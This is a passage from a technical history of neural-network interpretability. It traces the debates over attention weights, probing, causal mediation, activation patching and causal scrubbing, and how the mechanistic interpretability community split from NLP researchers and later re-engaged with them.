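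For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights or searched for very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and a different set highlighted "was", but the model gave the review a 1% probability of being positive in both cases. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction.

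This can happen because attention weights apply to the recurrent network's vectors, and the vector for "was" also contains information about the words around it. Suppose that θ · h_t lies between −4.7 and −4.5 at every position in the review. Any weighted average then lies in the same range, so the probability is about 1% whatever the attention weights are. This mixing of information across words would also explain why attention agreed better with gradients in the simpler classifier.

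Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second test. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text. No single trained model had produced those alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to minimise

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

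relative to the original model, where λ sets how strongly training favours different attention. Such models did exist. On four datasets they matched the original's accuracy with clearly different attention, though changing the attention was harder than the text-by-text search had suggested.

They also tested whether attention mattered at all. On a news dataset, giving every word the same weight lowered the classifier's score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so its attention weights could hardly explain its success. In another test, they used one model's attention weights in a simpler classifier that processed each word separately. On hospital records of possible diabetes patients, this classifier scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, 0.753 with the original model's weights, and only 0.503 with weights from the model trained to attend differently. On records of anaemia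 patients, however, the weights from both models worked equally well.

The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words matter for diabetes. This does not establish that they explain the original model, because weights that help a second classifier could mark words that are informative in general.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful account of what was responsible for the output, and two incompatible accounts cannot both be faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention offers an explanation, though not the only one, and that a plausible rationale can be useful even if others exist. But they agreed that their results should make anyone looking for one faithful explanation cautious. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights of trained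 classifiers and concluded that attention is only a noisy indicator of importance. In many cases, gradients predicted the effect of changing a weight better than the weight's size did.

Wiegreffe, who had taken part in the dispute, later observed with Saphra that mechanistic researchers studying attention in transformers also present attention patterns as maps of important tokens, but more often check them by intervening.

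### Erasing what a probe finds

Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by erasing a property from BERT's final layer and checking whether the model could still predict words. Two of them, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, also wrote the paper in which they asked researchers to separate plausible from faithful explanations.

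They started by training a linear probe for the property. If its weights form a vector w of length 1, they replaced every activation vector h with

h − (w · h) w

which removes everything the probe could read. They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

This procedure can remove too much. In the earlier example with a concept c and unrelated noise n, the two activations were c + n and n. The first probe finds their difference, c, and removing that direction leaves only their sum, c + 2n. A second probe may still detect a trace of the concept in that sum, but removing the sum would also destroy the noise, which the model might need for something else.

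Elazar and colleagues compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
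| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes could easily detect the start of a phrase, but erasing that information did not harm the model's performance, so the rest of the model apparently did not depend on it. Erasing the broad part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct part of speech back to the model and retrained its output step, accuracy recovered fully. Erasing grammatical dependencies removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, but removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage, so that result is hard to interpret.

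In these experiments, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. With that word masked, BERT's accuracy was 57.7% before any removal. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% after removing random directions. Phrase boundaries therefore seem to matter slightly when BERT predicts a word from its context.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by erasing the property. Six cases are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but one clear exception is enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily use what a probe can decode. The method removes only what linear probes can find, so it can miss information encoded in other ways. It also leaves the model with activations that no real sentence would produce, a problem shared by methods that blank out pixels or words.

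### Direct and indirect effects

Another way to test a component is to give it the activation it would have had for a different sentence. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) took this idea from Judea Pearl's work on causation. In Pearl's example, a drug acts on a disease directly but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The aspirin is a mediator, meaning that part of the drug's effect passes through it.

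The direct effect is what the drug would do if patients took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The indirect effect is what would happen if they did not take the drug but took as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Nobody can observe the same patient under both conditions, so medical researchers estimate these effects under assumptions. With a neural network, researchers can rerun the same sentence under any condition they like.

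Let x be 0 for the original prompt and 1 for an altered one. Let z(x) be the activation of some component under prompt x, and let y(x, z) be the output that results from prompt x when the component has activation z. Vig and colleagues measured effects in proportion to the original output:

total effect = y(1, z(1)) / y(0, z(0)) − 1

direct effect = y(1, z(0)) / y(0, z(0)) − 1

indirect effect = y(0, z(1)) / y(0, z(0)) − 1

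They averaged each effect over many prompts.

Suppose a neuron's activation is z = 4x and the output is y = 1 + 3x + 2z. The prompt affects the output along two paths, one through the neuron and one around it. The original output is 1. Changing the prompt and letting the neuron respond gives 1 + 3 + 8 = 12, a total effect of 11. Changing the prompt while holding the neuron at 0 gives 4, a direct effect of 3. Keeping the original prompt but setting the neuron to 4 gives 9, an indirect effect of 8. Here the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, but other networks behave differently:

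| Output, with z = 4x | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3x + 2z | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 + xz | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 + the larger of 4x and z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the second row, the output changes only if both paths are active, so changing one path at a time shows no effect. In the third row, either path is enough to change the output, so each seems to account for the whole effect. Vig and colleagues showed that the two effects add up if changing the mediator shifts the output by the same amount under either prompt. That was roughly true of the attention heads they studied, which surprised them because the model is highly non-linear.

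### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a family of language models OpenAI released in 2019. They measured bias as the probability of the pronoun that goes against a stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of the change was therefore 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

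Only part of that number reflects bias. A model that assigned "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" would still have a total effect of 13.1/1 − 1 = 12.1, because it would assign "he" a higher probability than "she" after "man". Components that mediate the effect might therefore represent gender in general as well as the stereotype.

To study neurons, they combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 for the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 for the same network with random weights. They then left "nurse" in the prompt but gave chosen neurons, at that word's position, the activations that "man" would have produced. Changing the most influential 4% of neurons together had as much effect as changing all of them.

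More than half of those neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer, partly because replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" amounts to changing the word in the prompt. The neurons also depended heavily on one another. When Vig and colleagues changed each neuron separately, the effects added up to only 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. A search that changes one neuron at a time could therefore miss most of their combined effect.

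To study attention heads, they used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the continuations "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the injured farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and measured how much of the effect of this change passed through each head's attention from the pronoun to the earlier words.

The small GPT-2 has 144 heads. Vig and colleagues repeatedly added the head that increased the indirect effect most, and found that 10 heads together matched the effect of all 144. The first six they added were in two neighbouring layers near the middle of the network. One of the strongest heads attended from the pronoun to the person who fits the stereotype, another to the words after that person, and a third to the other person. Many of the remaining heads reduced the effect, so the total for all 144 was lower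 than it would have been without them.

Unlike neurons, heads acted largely independently. The sum of their separate effects differed from their joint effect by at most about 11% across the versions of GPT-2. In all but the smallest version, the heads carried more of the effect than all other paths combined. Two other models that predict text from left to right showed similar patterns. In a large version of BERT, the effect seemed either concentrated in a few heads or spread out, depending on how the researchers scored the continuations.

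### Activation patching

Measuring an indirect effect this way is called activation patching. The researcher runs the model on one input (the source), copies a component's activation into a run on another input (the base), and compares the output with that of an unpatched run on the base.

The component itself produces the replacement activation when the word is "man", so the value is not artificial. The combination of activations can still be unusual, because the rest of the network is processing "nurse".

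Vig and colleagues credited the theory to Pearl and other statisticians. They also cited earlier interventions on language models, including amnesic probing and the 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues corrected a recurrent network's activations. One of them, Yonatan Belinkov, had complained in the 2018 survey he co-wrote that most analysis of language networks measured only correlation.

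### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Also in 2020, Geiger and colleagues exchanged activations between runs to test a specific hypothesis about what a component computes, whereas causal mediation measures how much of an effect passes through a component. They called the exchange an interchange intervention.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. A researcher thinks that it first computes s = a + b, stores s in a certain group of neurons, and then adds c. The base input is (1, 2, 3), and the source input is (4, 5, 6), for which s = 9. The researcher copies those neurons' activations from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

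If the network still answers 6, it doesn't use those neurons for this sum, even if a probe can read a + b from them perfectly. If it answers 15, the neurons probably hold the source's complete total. The researcher repeats the test with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts.

If the predictions hold for every variable in the proposed algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler causal model that responds to interventions as the network does. Geiger and colleagues developed this theory for neural networks in 2021, building on earlier work about causal models at different levels of detail. Establishing a causal abstraction is a higher standard than finding an influential component. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some researchers, including Geiger,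 would reserve the word "mechanistic" for explanations that follow the whole causal path from input to output. Induction heads, one of the best-known mechanistic findings, would not qualify because they cover only part of the path.

Even this stricter test needs a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study by Sutter and colleagues in which methods based on causal abstraction could produce explanations for random networks.

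The two groups introduced their techniques in the same year, so by the rule this report uses they count as parallel.

### Causal tracing and the question of credit

Many mechanistic researchers first met activation patching in a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, usually called the ROME paper after its method for editing facts. They wanted to find where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Their version, causal tracing, uses three runs:

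1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and gives "Paris" a high probability.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Eiffel Tower", and the probability of "Paris" falls.
3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but copies one activation from the clean run into it.

If the probability rises from 5% to 35% in the third run, the indirect effect of the restored activation is 30 percentage points. Repeating this for every layer and token maps where the information can be recovered. Meng and colleagues found strong effects in middle layers at the last token of the subject, and used this result to choose where to edit the model. Later work questioned whether causal tracing is a good guide for editing.

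Causal tracing is a form of causal mediation analysis that adds noise instead of changing a word. The technique was inherited, since Meng and colleagues cited Vig and colleagues, and Belinkov was an author of both papers. People lost sight of this connection as the technique spread. Nanda's guide credited activation patching to the ROME paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the guide also classified the technique as mechanistic interpretability but the paper as something else.

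## 2020–2023: Why mechanistic interpretability grew up as a separate community

The line Nanda drew in his guide between activation patching and the ROME paper makes sense as a boundary between groups of people, though no technical definition would separate the two. The groups first split in computer vision, where Chris Olah and colleagues deliberately distinguished their work from saliency maps. In 2021 they turned to language models, where NLP researchers were already doing similar work, and for about two years the two groups had little contact.

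### The Circuits thread

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying neural networks the way biologists study cells, by looking closely at single neurons and the weights between them. The essay opened the Circuits thread, a series of short articles by OpenAI researchers in the online journal Distill. The researchers mainly studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons. Distill invited anyone interested to join an open chat channel and asked experts in neighbouring fields for critical comments.

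Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative. The first was that features, such as curves or dog heads, are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in its activations. The second was that weights connect these features into circuits, which carry out algorithms that people can understand. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third.

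Their main example was a family of neurons that detect curves. Each neuron responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation. It receives input from simpler curve detectors, and the weights from one of these form a 5 × 5 grid. The large positive weights lie along a curve, so the neuron responds to short pieces of curve arranged along a longer one. The weights from simpler detectors for the opposite orientation are negative.

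Olah and colleagues tested this account with images of artificial curves. They also rotated photographs until one detector stopped responding and the next in the family started. Finally, they set weights by hand based on their understanding of the algorithm, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. A saliency map could highlight a curve in an image but would not show how the network detects it.

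In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compared this work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. They believed the Circuits project was the first to read meaningful algorithms off the weights between hidden layers. Barez and colleagues see a resemblance to 1990s research that described recurrent networks as finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. That research had a similar aim but recovered the automata from the networks' activations, so the Circuits project's claim about weights may still be correct.

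Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for this work. In posts from 2024 that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, Olah explained that the name was meant to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which many colleagues at Google Brain distrusted. Shortly before Olah left Google, a senior colleague had remarked that "all interpretability is bullshit", and Olah wanted such sceptics to reconsider.

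These recollections date from four years after the event. *Zoom In* does not cite the randomisation test that several saliency methods had failed. It objects more broadly that most interpretability research looks for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. It also proposes that researchers treat a claim about a circuit as a claim in natural science, and test it by predicting the effect of editing the weights, rather than judge explanations by benchmarks or user studies.

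The founders knew the vision literature they were leaving behind. *Zoom In* cites *Network Dissection*, Fong and Vedaldi's work on deleting parts of images, and one of the first papers on saliency maps. Olah had also co-written earlier articles on visualising neurons, and Voss and colleagues adapted many of their methods from one of these. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who criticise later developments, call the new approach crucial and novel within computer vision.

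### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

The term soon came to mean several things. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four:

- **Narrow technical:** research that finds the causal mechanisms by which a network's internal representations turn input into output.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research by the mechanistic interpretability community.
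- **Broad cultural:** any research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

The same study can count as mechanistic in one sense and not in another:

| Study | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues trace gender bias through GPT-2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| NLP researchers probe BERT for parts of speech | No | Yes | No | Yes |
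| Anthropic researchers describe neurons without intervening | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NLP researchers compare a model's inputs and outputs | No | No | No | Yes |

The first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, from Olah's group in 2021, described it as an attempt to reverse-engineer the detailed computations of transformers. Many later papers applied the term to any inspection of a model's internals. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda also starts from reverse engineering, but writes that the field "feels distinct" from the rest of interpretability and points to its culture and "research taste".

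That reply has some merit. Tracing every connection of a few neurons differs in style from training a probe on a standard dataset, even if both lead to a claim about what a network represents. But taste is hard to use as a boundary, as the treatment of activation patching shows. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* notes that the community still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

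### The move to language

Olah left OpenAI with Dario Amodei and others to found Anthropic. Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that they made interpretability central to the new company and decided to focus it on language models. NLP researchers had been studying such models for years, and their leading conference, ACL, had given interpretability its own track in 2020.

Saphra and Wiegreffe call the resulting split a historical accident. Mechanistic interpretability had offered something new in computer vision, but when it moved into NLP, it did not engage with researchers who already had similar goals and methods. Its work on induction heads still brought something new and excited NLP researchers, because it explained how pairs of attention heads interact, whereas earlier studies had mostly described heads individually.

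Machine learning researchers paid little attention to NLP at the time. Saphra found that at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. So Olah's group was not unusual in knowing the vision literature better than the NLP literature.

### Why the groups stayed apart

The communities wanted explanations for different reasons. XAI researchers wanted to help users and satisfy regulators, and many NLP researchers wanted to know what networks had learned about language. Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability came from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether, because they feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In his essay, Amodei compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. People worried about deception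 therefore want to look inside the model for evidence that does not depend on its answers, which a rejected loan applicant does not need.

They also met in different places. Mechanistic researchers talked on Discord and Slack and posted on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites popular with people concerned about AI risk. A forum post, also titled *Zoom In*, recommended Olah's essay when it came out. Some members of the alignment community argued against publishing interpretability research at all, because it might speed up the development of dangerous AI, while others wanted more contact with academics. ACL's preprint policy also made contact harder, because it discouraged submissions until 2024. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that mechanistic researchers may have read NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest, when many did not know the forums existed.

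New researchers had few chances to discover the older work. In popular tutorials, the earliest readings on language models dated from 2021 or 2022. Stephen Casper, an MIT PhD student working on AI safety, reported in 2023 that he had often heard junior researchers advised to start projects and not to spend much time on the literature. Nanda's guide was a partial exception because it recommended two well-known essays on the goals of interpretability, one co-written by Been Kim, who later led the work on concept activation vectors. But both essays cover interpretability in general, so they would not have led a reader to the research on probes or causal mediation.

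Funding and training reinforced the separation. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI risk, gave millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. From 2021, a training programme called MATS became a main way into the field for people without a background in machine learning. Student societies at elite universities also discussed AI risk and interpretability. Students could join the field through these societies and MATS without meeting an NLP researcher.

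Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributed. The account comes largely from Saphra and Wiegreffe, who took part in the events on the NLP side, and Casper's report of the advice is anecdotal. But each cause would tend to separate mechanistic interpretability from NLP research, even if nobody ignored that research on purpose.

### Casper's charge of reinvention

In February 2023 Casper made the complaint from inside the AI safety community. In a series of blog posts, Casper accused its interpretability researchers of reinventing, reframing or renaming existing work. A survey of methods that Casper had co-written contained 21 subsections, of which one was about circuits and only four drew substantially on the community's own research. Casper gave several examples:

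- Proposing an algorithm that a network might be running resembles program synthesis, an established field in which software writes programs to meet a specification.
- Finding out whether a model will misbehave in rare situations resembles searching for Trojans, hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model.
- One paper trained a classifier on a model's activations for pairs of true and false statements, but did not discuss earlier research on probes.
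- "Polysemanticity" and "superposition" were new names for what other researchers called entanglement.

Some readers agreed with Casper. One added that a new method for testing explanations of circuits looked much like Geiger and colleagues' earlier work on causal abstraction. Others thought Casper had gone too far. One found the connection to program synthesis possible but far from obvious, and much too weak to call reinvention. Another argued that deception is harder to define than a Trojan, because whether behaviour counts as deceptive depends on people's standards for the reasoning behind it. A third argued that reinventing and reframing ideas is valuable in itself.

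Casper discussed the charge in May 2023 with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research. Filan questioned the comparison with program synthesis, since a researcher studying a network has its weights as well as its task and outputs. Casper agreed that having the weights helps in practice but knew of no proof that it makes the problem easier. Casper also conceded that a second vocabulary can be useful, since computer scientists had learned more from Turing machines and the lambda calculus, two equivalent descriptions of computation, than they would have from either alone.

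When Filan asked which outside work the community was missing, Casper struggled to give a full answer but pointed to a list of 21 or 22 papers whose methods could help engineers find or fix faults in models. Most of the papers came from outside the community. Casper admitted that the selection was subjective, so the list reflects one informed critic's judgment and can't measure how much the community had overlooked.

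NLP researchers made similar complaints that year. Yonatan Belinkov, a co-founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one new paper ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Omitting better baselines is more serious than failing to give credit, because a method can look good merely by comparison with a weak alternative.

### Entanglement and superposition

Casper's most detailed example was a pair of terms from *Zoom In*, "polysemantic" and "superposition". InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and attributed them to superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over many neurons, presumably to fit in more features than it has neurons.

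Casper traced the older term to a 2012 paper by Bengio and colleagues, which described networks' representations as "entangled". A large literature on how to disentangle them followed. *Zoom In* mentions this literature in one sentence, without a citation, and says that it addresses essentially the same problem, but mostly for known features in generative models.

The two ideas overlap without being the same. In the interview with Filan, Casper used "entanglement" for any case in which neurons and concepts do not correspond one to one. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, x and y:

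a₁ = x + y, a₂ = x − y

Both neurons respond to both features, so they are polysemantic and the features are entangled. But a later layer can recover each feature exactly, since x = (a₁ + a₂)/2 and y = (a₁ − a₂)/2. Nanda defines superposition more narrowly, as representing more than n features in n dimensions. Adding a third feature, z, to the first neuron gives

a₁ = x + y + z, a₂ = x − y

If only one feature is present, with a strength of 1, the activations are (1, 1), (1, −1) or (1, 0), and a later layer can distinguish the three cases. If x and y are both present at that strength, the activations are (2, 0), the same as for z = 2. Rearranging two neurons cannot give each of the three features its own neuron. Superposition is therefore a special case of entanglement that needs a different remedy, which makes the separate term useful.

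The special case also had precedents. In 2016 Arora and colleagues argued that the vector for a word with several meanings, such as "tie", is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its separate meanings, and described the meanings as being in superposition. *Zoom In* doesn't cite them, but Amodei later credited them with the basic idea and traced it further back to compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing a signal from fewer measurements than it has components. Amodei credits the early mechanistic work on vision with the hypothesis that superposition explains why some neurons are uninterpretable.

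Even that hypothesis had a close precedent in XAI. Two years before *Zoom In*, Fong and Vedaldi argued in *Net2Vec* that some concepts must share units. *Zoom In* cites an earlier paper of theirs but not *Net2Vec*.

*Zoom In* offered new evidence from a circuit in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, which suggests that the mixing saves neurons and is not just a failure to tell the two apart. This is one case in one network, but neither word vectors nor *Net2Vec*'s trained combinations of units had shown a network mixing features it had already separated.

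Olah and colleagues rediscovered the argument that features outnumber neurons and must share them, because they cite neither earlier paper for it and have no author in common with either. They may still have known some of the background, since they thanked Bruno Olshausen for engaging with their work. Olshausen is a pioneer of sparse coding, a related technique from neuroscience. Casper himself says that Anthropic's main paper on superposition in 2022 discussed earlier research much more thoroughly.

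Filan asked what harm the separate vocabulary had done. Casper's example was the softmax linear unit, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022 to make neurons easier to interpret. It multiplies each activation by its softmax share:

output_i = x_i × softmax(x)_i

With two neurons at 4 and 1, the outputs are about 3.8 and 0.05, so the stronger neuron suppresses the weaker one. Casper pointed out that disentanglement researchers had long used this kind of competition, called lateral inhibition, along with other methods that the safety community rarely discussed. Filan replied that the Anthropic paper mentions lateral inhibition. Casper agreed that Anthropic's researchers probably knew the older work, and said the problem was which ideas circulated among the paper's readers. That narrower criticism is more convincing, though Casper did not identify a result that the community had missed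 because of the problem.

### Contact since 2023

By 2023 mechanistic interpretability was attracting more attention than the older fields. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked people preparing for a PhD which area excited them most, and they overwhelmingly named mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the movement with making the whole field of interpretability popular. Many NLP researchers adopted the label for their own work, partly because students and funders were looking for it.

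The groups also began to meet. BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, and Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic researchers to submit papers. Nanda acknowledged at the panel that these researchers had begun publishing at machine learning conferences but not specialised NLP venues. The following year, Nanda organised a workshop at ICML with Atticus Geiger, who had developed causal abstraction for neural networks, and Mor Geva, who came from NLP. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka judge that the clash eventually led both sides to re-examine and combine their methods, and note that many researchers now classify probing as mechanistic. The original contrast with saliency maps has also faded, since mechanistic researchers now use gradient-based attribution.

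By 2026 the communities were writing their history together. Barez and colleagues wrote their survey with Saphra and with Yanai Elazar, who led the work on amnesic probing. The survey includes studies of neural networks from the 1980s and 1990s in the history of mechanistic interpretability, although they predate the term. XAI researchers are also reading the newer work. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite Saphra and Wiegreffe, the list of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, and a forum post in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results.

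Some differences remain. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that NLP researchers made more use of linguistics and automata theory, while mechanistic researchers concentrated on circuits and often followed Anthropic's choice of topics. Mechanistic researchers and academics have also distrusted each other. Amodei complained of cultural resistance in universities and cited reports that ICML had rejected a popular mechanistic interpretability workshop on what looked like a pretext. Publication habits still differ enough that Barez and colleagues use colours in their overview of methods to separate formally published work from work without peer review.

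Peer review has not settled every disagreement either. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave competing explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but their experimental methods had made them impossible to compare. The 2026 paper proposes continuous reviewing, in which researchers keep adding criticisms, replications and negative results to a study after publication. Distill had tried something similar in 2020, when it asked for critical comments to publish alongside the Circuits articles.

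## 2021–2026: Activation patching meets the old questions about removal, gradients and localisation

Activation patching let researchers intervene in a language model instead of only observing it, but it brought back problems that XAI researchers had met when they altered images. Researchers have to choose what replaces the original activation. Testing components one by one is slow, so many researchers estimate the results from gradients, which can be near zero even where the true effect is large. A successful patch also does not always show where a model stores a fact or which components it needs. Mechanistic researchers solved some of these problems with borrowed tools and worked through others from scratch.

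### What to put in place of an activation

The classic way to remove a component is to set its activation to zero. A researcher can also replace the activation with its average over many inputs, or with its value on one other input, which is called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation among the other names for this last method.

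Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 6 when it is plural. The model's score for a plural verb is the activation minus 5, so a plural subject gives a score of 1. The effect of removing the neuron from a plural sentence depends on the replacement:

| Replacement | New activation | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5 | −6 |
| The average | 5 | 0 | −1 |
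| The value from a singular sentence | 4 | −1 | −2 |

Setting the activation to zero does by far the most damage, because training adapted the later layers to activations near 5. A second neuron might have an activation of 5 on every input. It carries no information about the subject, but setting it to zero makes it look important if the score depends on it.

In 2022 Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, advised against zeros for this reason. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) summarise the objection in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*: zeros may lie outside the normal range of activations, so the model can break even if the component was unimportant. Chan and colleagues also advised against averages. If a later neuron computes (a − 5)², its output is 1 for both singular and plural subjects, but the average activation makes it 0, which no real sentence produces.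 Hanna and colleagues still consider averages a reasonable alternative in practice.

Li and Janson proposed another constant in 2024, which they called optimal ablation. They choose the value that harms the model least:

a* = the a that minimises E[ loss of the model with the activation fixed at a ]

In the last example, if the correct output is always 1, the best constant is 4 or 6. Neither causes any loss, which correctly shows that this output does not depend on whether the subject is singular. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives two advantages of using such a constant. It is the same for every example, unlike a patched value, and it does less harm than an average.

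Patching has the advantage of giving a component a value that it actually produces on some other input. But the choice of that input determines what the experiment tests. In indirect object identification, a popular task, a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mueller and colleagues point out that if the other prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a narrower question than how it produces the right name.

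A patch can also have a strong effect because it destroys information rather than supplying it. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda describes copying activations from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum and measuring the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome". Patches at two tokens had a strong effect. Nanda suspected that one supplied information about the Eiffel Tower while the other only destroyed information about the Colosseum.

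In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2024) compared ways of corrupting a prompt and measuring the result, and found that these choices could change which components seemed important. They preferred replacing a word with another real word to adding the random noise that Meng and colleagues had used in causal tracing, because noise can produce embeddings unlike those of any word. They also recommended measuring the difference between two answers' logits, the raw scores a model gives tokens before the softmax.

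Measuring a patch by probability can make a large effect look small. If the right answer has a probability of 80% in the clean run and 0.08% in the corrupted run, a patch that recovers half of the difference in log probability raises the answer's probability only to about 2.5%. Nanda suspects that this is why Meng and colleagues had to restore windows of ten layers at a time to see clear effects.

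### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues gave their advice about ablation while presenting causal scrubbing, a method for testing a complete hypothesis about how a model produces some behaviour. The hypothesis specifies which properties of the input matter to each component. The researcher then replaces every activation with one from another input that shares those properties, and checks whether the model still performs as well.

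In the earlier network that adds a, b and c, the hypothesis is that certain neurons store s = a + b. For the input (1, 2, 3), the researcher can replace those neurons' activations with their values from (0, 3, 7). The answer should still be 6, because a + b is 3 for both inputs. An interchange intervention would instead use activations from an input with a different value of a + b, so the answer should change.

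Replacing only those neurons would prove little, because the answer would also stay at 6 if the network ignored them. Causal scrubbing therefore also uses activations from random inputs to replace everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. If a and b reach the output by another route, the answer will now be wrong.

Causal scrubbing is closely related to interchange interventions, which came two years earlier. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, co-wrote a comparison of the two methods in the same year.

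*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the move from replacing activations with zeros to replacing them with values from other inputs, but cites no XAI research on removing pixels or words. Hanna and colleagues cite saliency research for its work on gradients, but take the warning about zeros from Chan and colleagues. On this evidence, mechanistic researchers rediscovered the problem of choosing a replacement value. They inherited its most popular solution from NLP, since these papers trace patching to Vig and colleagues and to Geiger and colleagues.

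### Estimating a patch from its gradient

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component it tests. Even GPT-2 small, tiny by current standards, has 32,491 connections between its attention heads and blocks of neurons. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

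Attribution patching, which Nanda developed with colleagues at Anthropic, estimates all the effects at once. Let F(a) be the output when a component has activation a, and let a′ be its activation in the other run. Patching measures F(a′) − F(a). Near a, the function is close to its tangent:

F(a′) ≈ F(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇F(a)

Subtracting F(a) from both sides gives the estimate

effect of the patch ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇F(a)

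Two forward runs supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every component. Nanda estimated that the method would be about 30,000 times faster than patching each attention head at each position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. He recommended it for finding promising components, which researchers could then check with activation patching.

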